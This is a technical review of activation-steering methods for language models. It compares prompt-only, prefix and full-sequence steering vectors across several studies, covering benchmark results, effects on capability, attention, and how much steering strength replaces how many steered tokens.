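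Steering also slows generation. Xu and colleagues added a vector of zeros at every position in one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which left the text unchanged. With answers of up to 2,048 tokens, generation slowed by 14% for single requests and by 4% in large batches. A few thousand additions cannot account for that, so most of the slowdown probably comes from the software around them. Prompt-only steering and one-off cache edits can avoid much of this delay because neither requires any work during decoding.

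With prefix caching, a steering vector can take more memory than a written instruction. If a vector acts on every token of a 2,000-token system prompt, the server needs a separate copy of that prompt's cache for each vector and strength, at about a gigabyte per copy in Llama 2 7B. If a 100-token instruction is added to the end of the prompt instead, requests can still share the cache for the first 2,000 tokens. They can also share it if the vector acts only on generated tokens.

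### Checking that the vector went where it should

These checks catch most of the errors above:

1. Log the phase and the number of rows at every hook call. With a cache, the prefill rows should add up to the length of the prompt. If they fall short, the server has reused a stored prefix.
2. Copy the activation before the addition and subtract it afterwards. The difference should be αv at the chosen tokens and zero everywhere else. NNsight's guide warns that saving the "before" value without cloning it gives the modified array, so the difference would always be zero.
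3. Run the same fixed text with and without the vector and compare the caches. Keys and values should match in every layer up to and including the steered one. In later layers, they should first differ at the first steered token.
4. Run a short prompt alone, then in a batch with a longer one. The scores for the next token should agree up to rounding.
5. Turn the cache off and apply the vector to the same recorded positions. The scores should again agree.
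6. On a server, send a prompt with the vector and then without it, and compare the second result with one from a freshly started server. Repeat the test in the opposite order.

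## How well does steering only the prompt work?

Steering four prompt tokens can work slightly better than steering every token, at least for making short answers mention a chosen topic. The main evidence comes from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* by Bao, Li and colleagues (2026). They add one vector at one layer to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, as *ReFT* also does with its edits, and add nothing during decoding. They train the vector for those tokens and call it a prompt-only steering vector, or PrOSV. They tested it on instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion.

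### What the AxBench score measures

Most of the results are scores on the AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Each test pairs a concept with an unrelated instruction. The concept might be "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects" and the instruction "What colors are typically associated with Christmas?" A good answer names the colours and uses some biochemical terms.

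A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). *MAxBench* (2026) defines a concept score of 0 as absent, 1 as present but unnatural or used in the wrong sense, and 2 as clear and correct. The judge rates fluency from the answer alone, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026).

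The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer that ignores the question scores 0 even if it mentions the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then takes the ordinary average across answers. An average of 0.7 can therefore come from a mix of good answers and zeros.

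AxBench tests concepts that an answer should mention, rather than behaviours such as flattery. Bao and colleagues expect prompt-only vectors to work for behaviours too, but did not test this. Their reason is that simple difference-in-means vectors steer behaviours well, yet score only 0.297 and 0.322 on AxBench for the two Gemma models. The answers also stop at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

### Training the vector and its strength together

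A trained vector usually needs a separate search for its strength. For each concept, AxBench tries 14 strengths on ten instructions, which produces 140 answers. It uses five of the instructions to pick the strength and the other five to score it.

If the strength is fixed at 1 during training, the vector barely works, even after a search for the best strength to use afterwards. Full-sequence vectors trained this way scored 0.072 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) got much better vectors by drawing a random strength at each training step, but they still had to do the search. Bao and colleagues instead learn the strength α and the direction v together.

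This is harder than it sounds because the model only receives the product αv. One training step changes that product by

Δ(αv) = Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

The first term comes from learning the strength, the second from learning the direction, and the third from changing both at once. Training becomes unstable if any term is far too large. If the first or second is far too small, the model effectively learns only the strength or only the direction.

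Bao and colleagues ask how to keep all three terms at a sensible size as the model's width, n, grows. They train with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales gradients so that each step is about as large as the learning rate. This makes the third term about as large as the product of the two learning rates. That product therefore has to stay roughly constant as n changes, so a higher learning rate for the direction requires a lower one for the strength. The starting values must also not grow faster with n than their learning rates do.

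They satisfy these conditions by starting the entries of v at a typical size of 1/√n and α at a multiple of √n. In Gemma 2 2B, n is 2,304 and √n is 48, so the entries of v start at around 0.02 and α starts at 48 times a constant.

The theory doesn't determine the constants, so Bao and colleagues search for them once for each model and layer. In all three models, the highest concept scores came from starting α at more than √n and giving it a higher learning rate than v. After this tuning, each new concept needs only one training run, on 72 sample answers, and no search for steering strength. Training on fewer sample answers also works, but less well. With three, prompt-only vectors for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.438.

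They train with two objectives. The language-modelling objective makes the sample answers, which mention the concept, more probable. The preference objective, SimPO, makes each sample answer more probable relative to a neutral answer to the same question.

### Can an existing full-sequence vector be reused?

Bao and colleagues argue that a full-sequence vector can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because its strength would need a new search and its direction would probably be wrong too. They compared prompt-only and full-sequence vectors for the same concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were between 0 and 0.25. Vectors that steered the same tokens but were trained with different objectives had similarities above 0.5.

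A cosine similarity of 0.25 is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, so the vectors may have something in common. But it also means that only about 6% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

This is indirect evidence, since two quite different directions can both steer a model towards a concept. A direct test would add full-sequence vectors at the four prompt tokens, retune their strengths, and score the answers. The results also apply only to trained vectors. Bao and colleagues leave difference-in-means vectors, which most people use, to future work.

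### Which prompt tokens should receive the vector?

Bao and colleagues compared locations by training separate vectors for each choice of tokens, using ten concepts per model. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens. The table shows the best overall score and the best concept score for each location. The researchers selected these scores separately, so the two may come from different training settings.

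| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B: overall / concept | Gemma 2 9B: overall / concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall / concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and answer token | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First one and last one | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 1.12 | 1.10 / 1.24 |
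| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores on every model, higher even than those from full-sequence steering. A model can therefore keep mentioning a concept without being steered during decoding. But the overall scores were poor because the answers followed the instruction less well. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model attends to the concept at the expense of the task. Steering the whole prompt also changes the keys and values of the instruction's words, which could make the instruction harder for the model to use.

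Steering two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the best overall score on all three models, but the lead over one or four tokens at each end is at most 0.06, which could easily be noise with ten concepts. Steering the first two tokens as well as the last two raised the overall score by 0.21 on Gemma 2 9B, but only by 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.05 on Qwen.

The first author's blog post, *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026), points out that all four tokens come from the chat template rather than the user. Gemma's template opens with a beginning-of-text marker and a start-of-turn marker, and ends with the word "model" and a line break.

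The opening tokens can't attend to anything the user writes, so their steered keys and values are the same for every prompt. The closing tokens have already attended to the instruction. Steering the last of them can also directly affect the first word of the answer.

Bao and colleagues calculate that steering four tokens cuts the arithmetic used for steering 37-fold for a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, because the software adds the vector at 4 tokens instead of 148. In Llama 2 7B, this saves only about 590,000 of roughly 1.9 trillion total operations. The practical benefit is that no steering code has to run during decoding.

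### How does it compare with full-sequence steering and prompting?

For the main comparison, Bao and colleagues used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen, and steered two tokens at each end. In the prompting baseline, a request to include the concept comes before the user's instruction. These requests average 93 tokens.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
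| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| *Language-modelling objective* | | | |
| Full-sequence, strength found by search | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Full-sequence, strength learned | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt-only, strength learned | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| *Preference objective* | | | |
| Full-sequence, strength found by search | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Full-sequence, strength learned | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
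| Prompt-only, strength learned | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Prompt-only vectors scored higher than full-sequence vectors in all six comparisons that used a learned steering strength, mainly because the model followed the instruction better. Concept scores were sometimes slightly lower, and fluency was about the same.

The lead is convincing only on Qwen. Scores vary a lot between concepts (standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.40). If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of a difference is about 0.02 on the Gemma models and 0.05 on Qwen. The leads of 0.13 and 0.12 on Qwen are then about two and a half standard errors, while the leads of 0.02 to 0.04 on Gemma are less than two. Comparing the methods concept by concept would measure the lead more precisely.

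By the same calculation, prompt-only steering and prompting perform equally well on Qwen. Prompting is clearly better on Gemma 2 9B, while prompt-only steering is better on Gemma 2 2B, especially with the preference objective. Prompting is more consistent across concepts.

The steering strength matters about as much as the choice of tokens. With the language-modelling objective on Qwen, learning the strength raised the full-sequence score by 0.12, and steering only the prompt raised it by another 0.13. Bao and colleagues also used all ten test instructions to pick the best strength for the older full-sequence vectors, which gives those vectors an unfair advantage. With the preference objective, they reached 1.138 on Qwen, above the prompt-only score of 1.102. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from poorly chosen strengths.

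Prompt-only steering can also fail completely. On Gemma 2 2B, its ten worst concepts were all about code or mathematics, such as HTML markup and the symbols that end a comment in code. Six of them had an average concept score of zero. It's hard to work an end-of-comment marker into advice about baking a cake, so the low scores may be partly due to the test.

The blog post gives an example in which prompt-only steering produced the better answer. The model was asked about the book *The Art of Thinking Clearly* while being steered towards video and multimedia. With full-sequence steering, it wrote that the book often incorporates videos, which can't be true. With prompt-only steering, it wrote that the book often serves as the basis for videos, which also includes the concept but could be true.

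### What does it cost in other abilities?

Bao and colleagues steered the models towards 50 concepts while testing them on tinyGSM8K, a set of 100 grade-school maths problems. Without steering, the models solved 79%, 93% and 97% of the problems. The researchers also tested whether steering still worked when the prompt said to avoid the concept. GPT-4o-mini added this instruction to ordinary requests, for example by asking for places to visit in November without any mention of night-time. Answers still scored higher for including the concept, so a high score means that the steering overrode the instruction.

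The table gives both results for the language-modelling objective.

| Method | Maths accuracy lost, in percentage points: Gemma 2B / Gemma 9B / Qwen | Overall score when told to avoid the concept: Gemma 2B / Gemma 9B / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 0.102 / 0.080 / 0.125 |
| Full-sequence | 68.3 / 84.4 / 90.4 | 0.590 / 0.791 / 0.914 |
| Full-sequence at 80% strength | 62.3 / 60.6 / 64.3 | 0.304 / 0.328 / 0.665 |
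| Full-sequence at 50% strength | 45.4 / 17.8 / 15.0 | 0.095 / 0.124 / 0.149 |
| Prompt-only | 28.5 / 24.6 / 18.8 | 0.427 / 0.582 / 0.707 |

At full strength, full-sequence steering left the models almost unable to solve these problems. Prompt-only steering lowered scores by 19 to 29 points, a much smaller drop but still a large one for a vector unrelated to maths. Prompting lowered scores the least.

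Some of this loss comes from the format of the answers. When steered towards programming concepts, a model sometimes wrote Python code that would have computed the right answer. Bao and colleagues counted such responses as wrong for every method because the number itself didn't appear.

In an appendix result that the headline comparison leaves out, full-sequence steering at half strength lost less maths accuracy than prompt-only steering on the two larger models. It also did better on tinyMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scoring 71.4% against 55.4% on one model and 62.7% against 58.4% on the other. With the preference objective, half-strength steering did worse than prompt-only steering on maths but better on tinyMMLU, and its average over the two tests was slightly higher. On Gemma 2 2B, prompt-only steering kept more accuracy on both tests with either objective.

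Much of the damage from full-sequence steering therefore comes from its strength. But weakening the vector made it easy to override. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid the concept, half-strength vectors worked little better than a written request, while prompt-only vectors kept most of their effect.

The best evidence for prompt-only steering comes from comparing it with full-sequence vectors turned down to 80% strength. On every model and with both objectives, the turned-down vectors had lower average accuracy over the two tests than prompt-only steering, and lower scores under the instruction to avoid the concept. So when a user may try to switch the steering off, steering only the prompt works better than turning down a full-sequence vector.

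It's unclear whether prompt-only vectors are better than half-strength ones for cooperative users, because Bao and colleagues didn't report how well half-strength vectors work on ordinary AxBench instructions. If half-strength vectors keep most of their effect there, they could be as good as prompt-only vectors on the larger models. The researchers also didn't vary the strength of the prompt-only vectors, which might reduce accuracy less at a lower strength too.

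### Does prompt-only steering preserve attention?

Bao and colleagues suggest that prompt-only steering does less damage because it disturbs attention less. This would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that redirected attention can make a model overlook facts in its prompt.

Their evidence is attention maps for one concept (references to dates and publication information) and one instruction, "How can I make a cake?" They added the steering vectors at the output of layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, fixed the first words of the answer, and compared the eight attention heads in layer 11. With full-sequence steering, three of the heads almost stopped attending to the words of the instruction, and attention moved to the beginning-of-text marker. With prompt-only steering, the maps looked much like those of the unsteered model.

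One example can't show that this happens in general, and layer 11 is a poor layer to test. It is the first layer affected, so every unsteered token has the same query and key there as in the unsteered model. Prompt-only steering can change how much attention goes to the four steered tokens, but attention to the other tokens must keep its original proportions. This partly guarantees that the maps will be similar. Later layers would be a better test because the effect can have spread to other tokens by then.

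The maps also don't link the change in attention to the loss of accuracy. That would require at least measuring attention while the model solves maths problems.

### What happens with longer prompts and answers?

When a prompt gets longer, four steered tokens may receive a smaller share of the attention, which would weaken their effect. The maths test gives some evidence on this, because each prompt includes five worked examples and averages about 1,000 tokens. Bao and colleagues scored the answers for the concept as well as for accuracy. These are the results for the language-modelling objective:

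| Method | Gemma 2 2B: overall / concept | Gemma 2 9B: overall / concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall / concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.029 / 1.124 | 1.333 / 1.329 | 1.472 / 1.551 |
| Full-sequence | 0.657 / 1.184 | 0.640 / 0.956 | 0.749 / 1.024 |
| Prompt-only | 0.362 / 0.330 | 0.489 / 0.506 | 1.036 / 1.016 |

On the Gemma models, prompt-only steering often failed to introduce the concept, although the answers followed the instruction almost perfectly. Prompt-only vectors preserved more of these models' maths accuracy partly because they had less effect on the answers. On Qwen, prompt-only and full-sequence steering had nearly the same concept scores, so the accuracy advantage of prompt-only steering is more meaningful there.

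Bao and colleagues attribute Qwen's better result to its size and ability. But it is the only model from its family in the study, so the difference could also come from its training or its chat template. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long prompts contain five examples of answers without the concept, which the model may imitate. Adding irrelevant text to ordinary AxBench instructions would test the effect of length more directly.

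Steering only the prompt may also work less well for longer answers. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tested two larger Gemma 3 models with answers of up to 768 tokens. A version of representation fine-tuning that edits only prompt tokens scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.13 to 0.44 on the 27-billion-parameter one, depending on the training objective. Steering vectors scored between 1.2 and 1.3 on both. On the smaller Gemma 2 models, with answers of up to 128 tokens, the prompt-only method usually matched or beat the vectors.

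Answer length may not be the cause. The larger models also differ in other ways, and the prompt-only method learns a more complicated edit, which may need more tuning. LoRA, which changes the model's weights and so acts on every token, also fell behind steering vectors on the larger models, though by much less.

Bao and colleagues allowed answers of up to 512 tokens on the maths problems, but they gave each answer a single concept score. An answer that mentions the concept only in its first sentence could score as well as one that mentions it throughout.

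## Must steering continue through the answer, or is the start enough?

Bao and colleagues trained their vectors to act on a few prompt tokens, but an ordinary difference-in-means vector can be added either once, at the last prompt token, or repeatedly until the answer ends. Two studies have compared these options and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, found that steering only the first step usually failed. In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu found that steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering all of them, and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

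### Four schedules on Mistral 7B

Scalena and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. To make a vector for Italian, they gave the model four example questions with Italian answers, then the same questions with English answers, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They averaged the outputs over 30 such pairs and subtracted the English average from the Italian one. They repeated this at each step of the answer, so each step i has its own vector Δᵢ. Then they asked a new question without any examples and, at each step i, added αᵢΔᵢ to the output of every head in every layer.

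They compared four ways of setting the strength αᵢ over an answer of M steps:

| Schedule | Strength at step i | Five steps, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | α at step 1, then 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fixed | α | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Diminishing | α(1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)) | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Dynamic | Computed from the model's predictions at that step | Varies, up to 2 |

Step 1 is the pass that produces the first word, so the start schedule steers only the last prompt token. The diminishing schedule adds half as much total steering as the fixed one.

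The researchers tried to make the model answer English questions in Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese, give safe or unsafe answers, and write formally or informally. Automatic classifiers scored the results.

The start schedule did poorly on everything except safe and formal answers, which Mistral tends to give anyway. It almost never changed the language. In one example, the researchers steered the model towards Italian and asked it to name two types of desert biome. At strength 1, the answer began with "Due", Italian for "two". But "due" is also an English word, and the model continued in English: "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". With fixed steering at the same strength, it wrote a normal Italian sentence beginning "Due tipi di biomi desertici".

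Other answers to the same question show how much the language of the output depends on the first word. Start-only steering produced French and Spanish at strengths 1.5 and 2. When steered towards Chinese, the model began with "1." and wrote an English list. A numeral fits any language, so it did not make the model more likely to continue in Chinese.

Start-only steering sometimes changed the opening of an answer without changing the behaviour. Mistral normally refused a question about misusing a painkiller, beginning with "I cannot answer that question". Start-only steering towards unsafe answers changed this opening to "To answer your question directly, it is important to note that", but the classifier still rated the answer safe at every strength from 1 to 4.

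Fixed steering worked much better, but high strengths made the text less fluent. At strength 4, the answer about deserts was a jumble of mostly Italian words. The diminishing schedule kept most of the effect and produced more fluent text at the same starting strength, although high strengths still caused problems with safety and formality.

The study's fluency measure makes the start schedule look worse than it was. The measure is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and the study calculates it with the four examples as context. After four Italian answers, even good English is improbable, so the fluent English sentence about the arid climate scored 26.75 above the baseline, while the jumbled Italian scored only 5.09. For language steering, the measure partly penalizes an answer for not switching back to Italian.

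### Setting the strength from the shift in predictions

The dynamic schedule is based on the idea that a model already writing Italian doesn't need much more steering towards Italian. At each step, Scalena and colleagues run the model once without steering and once at strength 2. From each prediction they keep only the most likely tokens, enough to cover a set share of the probability, such as 50%. They pool these tokens and rescale both sets of probabilities to add up to one. The strength is then

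αᵢ = min(Σ p log(p/q), 2)

where p is a token's probability without steering, q is its probability at strength 2, and the sum runs over the pooled tokens. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Due" 0.1, and steering swaps them. The divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76, so steering is at nearly its maximum strength. A few words later, both the steered and unsteered models may give the same Italian word a high probability, 0.9 in one and 0.95 in the other, with a single alternative. The divergence is then about 0.02, so steering almost stops.

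The steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. For language, this happened once the model had written a few complete words, and for unsafe answers, once it had started to comply. When the researchers steered two properties at once, such as Italian and informality, the dynamic schedule usually gave the best balance of effect and fluency.

So even the study where start-only steering failed found that most of the steering was needed near the start. Steering one token was not enough for Italian, but steering a few might have been.

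The rule measures only how steering would change the next token, not how the altered keys and values would affect later tokens that read them. A strength near zero means that steering now would hardly change the next token, but it could still change later ones.

### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu use the name Prefix Steering for adding a vector at the last prompt token and, optionally, the next few generated tokens. The strength is the same at all k steered tokens. They mostly tested k = 1 and k = 5, and compared them with full steering, which starts at the same token and continues to the end of the answer.

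They used difference-in-means vectors, rescaled to length one and added to the residual stream at a single layer. They tested strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the activations at that layer. For each model and behaviour, they used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered score on a capability test. They also tested COAST, which rotates each activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

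The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each answer showed the behaviour:

| Task | Input | What counts as success | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests | No substantive harmful help | MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam |
| Sentiment | Negative sentences | A clearly positive response | MMLU-Pro |
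| Politeness | Impolite messages | A courteous response | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | Maths problems | Last line gives the answer in a LaTeX box | Accuracy on the same problems |
| Plain answer | Maths problems | Last line gives the answer in plain text | Accuracy on the same problems |

The results are curves that plot capability against control, with one point for each steering strength. A method has the better curve if it keeps more capability at the same level of control. On the safety task with OLMo 3 7B, both one-token and five-token steering had better curves than full steering. Steering for longer added a little control but reduced capability further. A higher strength partly made up for steering fewer tokens. With full steering, a higher strength made the model only slightly safer and much less capable.

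The pattern was similar across the four models and five tasks, although full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Prompting also did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better than prompting on safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their mathematical answers, so a written request for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

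Two features of the design may favour short prefixes. First, the strengths tested are a factor of ten apart, so the best strength for full steering could easily lie untested between 0.1 and 1. This gap matters less for steering a single token if that works over a wider range of strengths. Second, the first three tasks measure control and capability on different prompts, so a vector added once may preserve exam scores partly because it has little effect on long exam answers, as Bao and colleagues' vectors did on the Gemma models. The maths tasks avoid this by measuring format and accuracy on the same answers.

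### Can the start control how an answer ends?

The maths tasks are also the best evidence that a vector added to the prompt can affect text generated much later. Zhu and Zhu took the activations at the last prompt token when the prompt included a formatting instruction, and subtracted the activations for the same problems without the instruction. They added the resulting vector to prompts that lacked the instruction. The model worked through the problem, in an answer of up to 4,096 tokens, before it reached the line where the format mattered.

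Steering only the first token or the first five tokens still worked. This is harder to explain than it would be for a refusal, where a first word like "Sorry" makes the rest likely. The first step of a calculation is a poor guide to whether the final answer will have a box around it.

The reasoning may still contain clues to the answer's format. For example, a model that writes its intermediate results in LaTeX may be more likely to box the last one. Zhu and Zhu don't separate the effect of such clues from that of the altered cache. Formatting the final answer also takes only a single decision, so keeping to a format in every paragraph would be a harder test.

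### Is stopping better than fading out?

Steering strength can also be reduced gradually. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering only short prefixes with linear decay, exponential decay, the dynamic schedule of Scalena and colleagues, and ACT, a method that steers more when a classifier detects less of the behaviour in the current activation.

None of these schedules consistently beat steering a short prefix on both control and capability. Steering one token generally preserved the most capability, while steering five gave more control but preserved somewhat less capability. The other schedules gave even more control in several settings.

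The comparison includes nothing between five tokens and the much slower schedules. The exponential schedule multiplies the strength by e^(−t/128) at step t, so the strength is still at 37% after 128 tokens. Over a 512-token answer, the total steering equals about 126 tokens at full strength. A schedule that faded over 20 or 30 tokens might have done better than either.

The adaptive methods may also have been at a disadvantage because Zhu and Zhu tuned the strength of Prefix Steering for each model and behaviour, but kept the dynamic schedule's original cap of 2 and ACT's original settings. Those values came from experiments with other models and vectors, and strengths rarely transfer well from one model or vector to another.

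An earlier paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), also found that reducing the steering strength over time worked better than strong constant steering, which made maths answers collapse into repetition. It also rescaled each steered activation to its original length, which limits how much a large vector can distort the activation.

### When can one steered token replace an instruction?

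Zhu and Zhu justify early steering by comparing it with a prompt. An instruction also appears only at the beginning, but the model keeps attending to it as it writes. They prove that, for a single attention head, one steered token can stand in for an added word.

The theorem leaves out normalisation and the rotation of queries and keys. It assumes that every other token's activation stays the same and that the later token reading the prompt has the same query q in both cases. It also needs a direction z that changes the steered token's attention score but not its value:

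W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

Under these assumptions, some vector r makes the head's output identical in the two cases. The condition on z is easy to meet because W_V in Llama 2 7B maps 4,096 numbers to 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score.

The construction is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that before the softmax rescales them, the last prompt token has weight 2 and value 3, the extra word has weight 1 and value 6, and everything else has a total weight of 7 and an average value of 1. With the extra word, the head's output is

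(2 × 3 + 1 × 6 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 1.9

Without that word, the last prompt token needs a weight of 3 and a value of 4 to give the same output, because (3 × 4 + 7 × 1) / 10 is also 1.9. One part of r raises the value from 3 to 4. A multiple of z then adjusts the score so that it ends up higher than before by log(3/2), or about 0.41, which raises the weight from 2 to 3.

The same r also works for any query that differs from q only in directions perpendicular to both the difference between the two tokens' keys and the change r makes to the steered token's key. For any other query, the error grows at most in proportion to its distance from this set of queries.

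Steering more tokens doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt better. Longer instructions and more steered tokens make an exact match harder to keep, because each can add another direction in which the query mustn't change. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow with both the length of the instruction and the number of steered tokens.

The steering experiments don't use these constructed vectors. Zhu and Zhu say the constructed vectors are highly correlated with difference-in-means vectors, but their appendix describes only a partial alignment, measured for safety in one model. The theorem makes early steering plausible, but we need the experiments to tell whether it works with ordinary vectors.

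### How much strength replaces how many tokens?

Their other main result concerns the trade-off between the number of steered tokens and the strength. Suppose that one method adds λr at every token in a set S, and another adds βr at only one of them, token j. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head's output moves by the same amount when

β = λ × (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

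Suppose the steered tokens receive 0.30 of a head's attention in total, and the chosen token receives 0.10. Steering all of them at strength 0.1 shifts the output by 0.1 × 0.30 W_V r = 0.03 W_V r. Steering only the chosen token requires a strength of 0.1 × 0.30 / 0.10 = 0.3 to produce the same shift.

In reality, the vector also changes the keys, so the weights move. Zhu and Zhu show that the two outputs differ by at most

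(|c|/4) × [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²) ‖W_V r‖]

where c is the change in attention score from adding r once, and D is the largest distance between any two of the original values. If c is zero, the match is exact. If c is 0.5, the chosen token's weight rises from 0.10 to about 0.114, and the total weight on S rises from 0.30 to about 0.311 under the weaker steering. The added values then contribute 0.0343 and 0.0311 times W_V r, so the single token overshoots by about 10%.

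The match gets less reliable when the chosen token receives little attention. If its weight were 0.01 instead of 0.10, β would be 3, and the β² term in the bound would be a hundred times as large.

Assuming fixed attention weights may be reasonable for refusal, since Cheng and colleagues found that changes in those weights contributed little to it. The test on OLMo 3 7B also supports the formula for the outputs of attention heads. But the model could still write different text, for several reasons.

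The required strength changes during the answer. Suppose that 200 tokens later, the steered tokens receive 0.60 of the attention and the last prompt token only 0.02. Matching continuous steering at strength 0.1 would then take a single addition at strength 3 instead of 0.3. A vector added once can't match continuous steering at both moments. It can't match it in every head either, because each head distributes its attention differently. In the related problem of imitating an added word, Zhu and Zhu construct a case in which each of two heads can be matched separately but no single vector works for both.

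Continuous steering also acts on the current token, changing its query and directly affecting the next prediction through the residual stream. The formula leaves out these effects because it holds the current token fixed. Changes in one layer then alter the queries, keys and values in the next, and once the two methods choose different words, they continue from different text.

Zhu and Zhu don't claim equivalence during free generation, and they don't use the formula to choose strengths for their behavioural tests. Matching full steering exactly might be undesirable, since it could also reproduce its damage.

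Measured limits on steering strength don't follow the formula closely. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* set a maximum strength for each choice of tokens, guided by the point at which the text broke down. The maximum was 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama, both when steering the last prompt token and when steering every output token. It was 5 for both models when steering all prompt tokens. If the effects simply added up, steering every output token should have required a much lower limit than steering the last prompt token.

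### Why do the two studies disagree?

Start-only steering failed in one study and worked in the other. The token position doesn't explain this, since both studies steer the last prompt token, but they differ in almost everything else.

The choice of component probably doesn't explain the difference. Scalena and colleagues added vectors in every layer, which changes the steered token's keys and values in all layers after the first. Zhu and Zhu added theirs in one layer, which changes the keys and values only in the layers above it. If anything, later tokens attend to altered keys and values in more layers under Scalena and colleagues' method.

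Steering strength may explain part of the difference. Steering a single token takes a larger vector than steering a whole answer, and Zhu and Zhu allowed vectors up to ten times as long as a typical activation. Scalena and colleagues used vectors up to four times the difference they had measured between their two sets of examples. When they asked the model about deserts, French appeared only when the strength rose from 1 to 1.5. But more strength didn't produce an Italian answer. At 3, the model wrote "due deserts and arid deserts", and at 4 it answered in English.

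The newer models might also respond better to early steering, but nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

The behaviours seem more important. Safe, positive and polite answers are close to what chat models produce by default. Start-only steering also scored well on safe and formal answers in the older study, where it had little to change. In the newer study, it had to raise the rate of safe answers above an unsteered baseline, but it was still pushing the model in a direction it already tended to go. Answering an English question in Chinese goes against both the model's default and the language of the prompt.

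The tasks define success differently, which widens the gap. A refusal can count as a success from its first sentence, and the formatting tasks check only the last line. But a language classifier is applied to the whole answer, so one Italian word followed by fifty English ones counts as a failure.

Steering a single early step can work very well when the resulting text leads the model to continue the behaviour. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B at one decoding step on grade-school maths problems. Steering made "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution, the most likely first word. The effect weakened when a later step was steered instead, gradually with ten internal reasoning-related features but sharply after the first step with only one. By a later step, the model may already have started giving an answer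 without working, and some of those answers were only about three tokens long.

Steering one step produces both "Let" and "Due", each a single word, but "Let" strongly suggests what should follow, while "Due" allows an English continuation that suits the English question better. This difference seems the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement. Plain-text formatting doesn't fit it neatly, because a short prefix still worked even though the behaviour went against the models' habits and wasn't obvious from the first word.

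None of the studies tests steering only the first five tokens on the language task. Once a model has written "Due tipi di biomi", an English continuation is very unlikely. If five tokens were enough for Italian and Chinese, the conflict between the studies' results would mostly be about one token versus a few, but if the model returned to English, the conflict would be more basic.

### When continuous steering is most useful

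The case for continuous steering is strongest when one instance of a behaviour doesn't lead to the next. An answer that mentions weddings once can easily move on to something else. A story stays frightening only if the model keeps adding frightening details, and an assistant that should express doubt about every uncertain claim may write several paragraphs before it reaches one. In each case, the existing text makes the model only slightly more likely to continue the behaviour, and the original prompt may make it less likely to.

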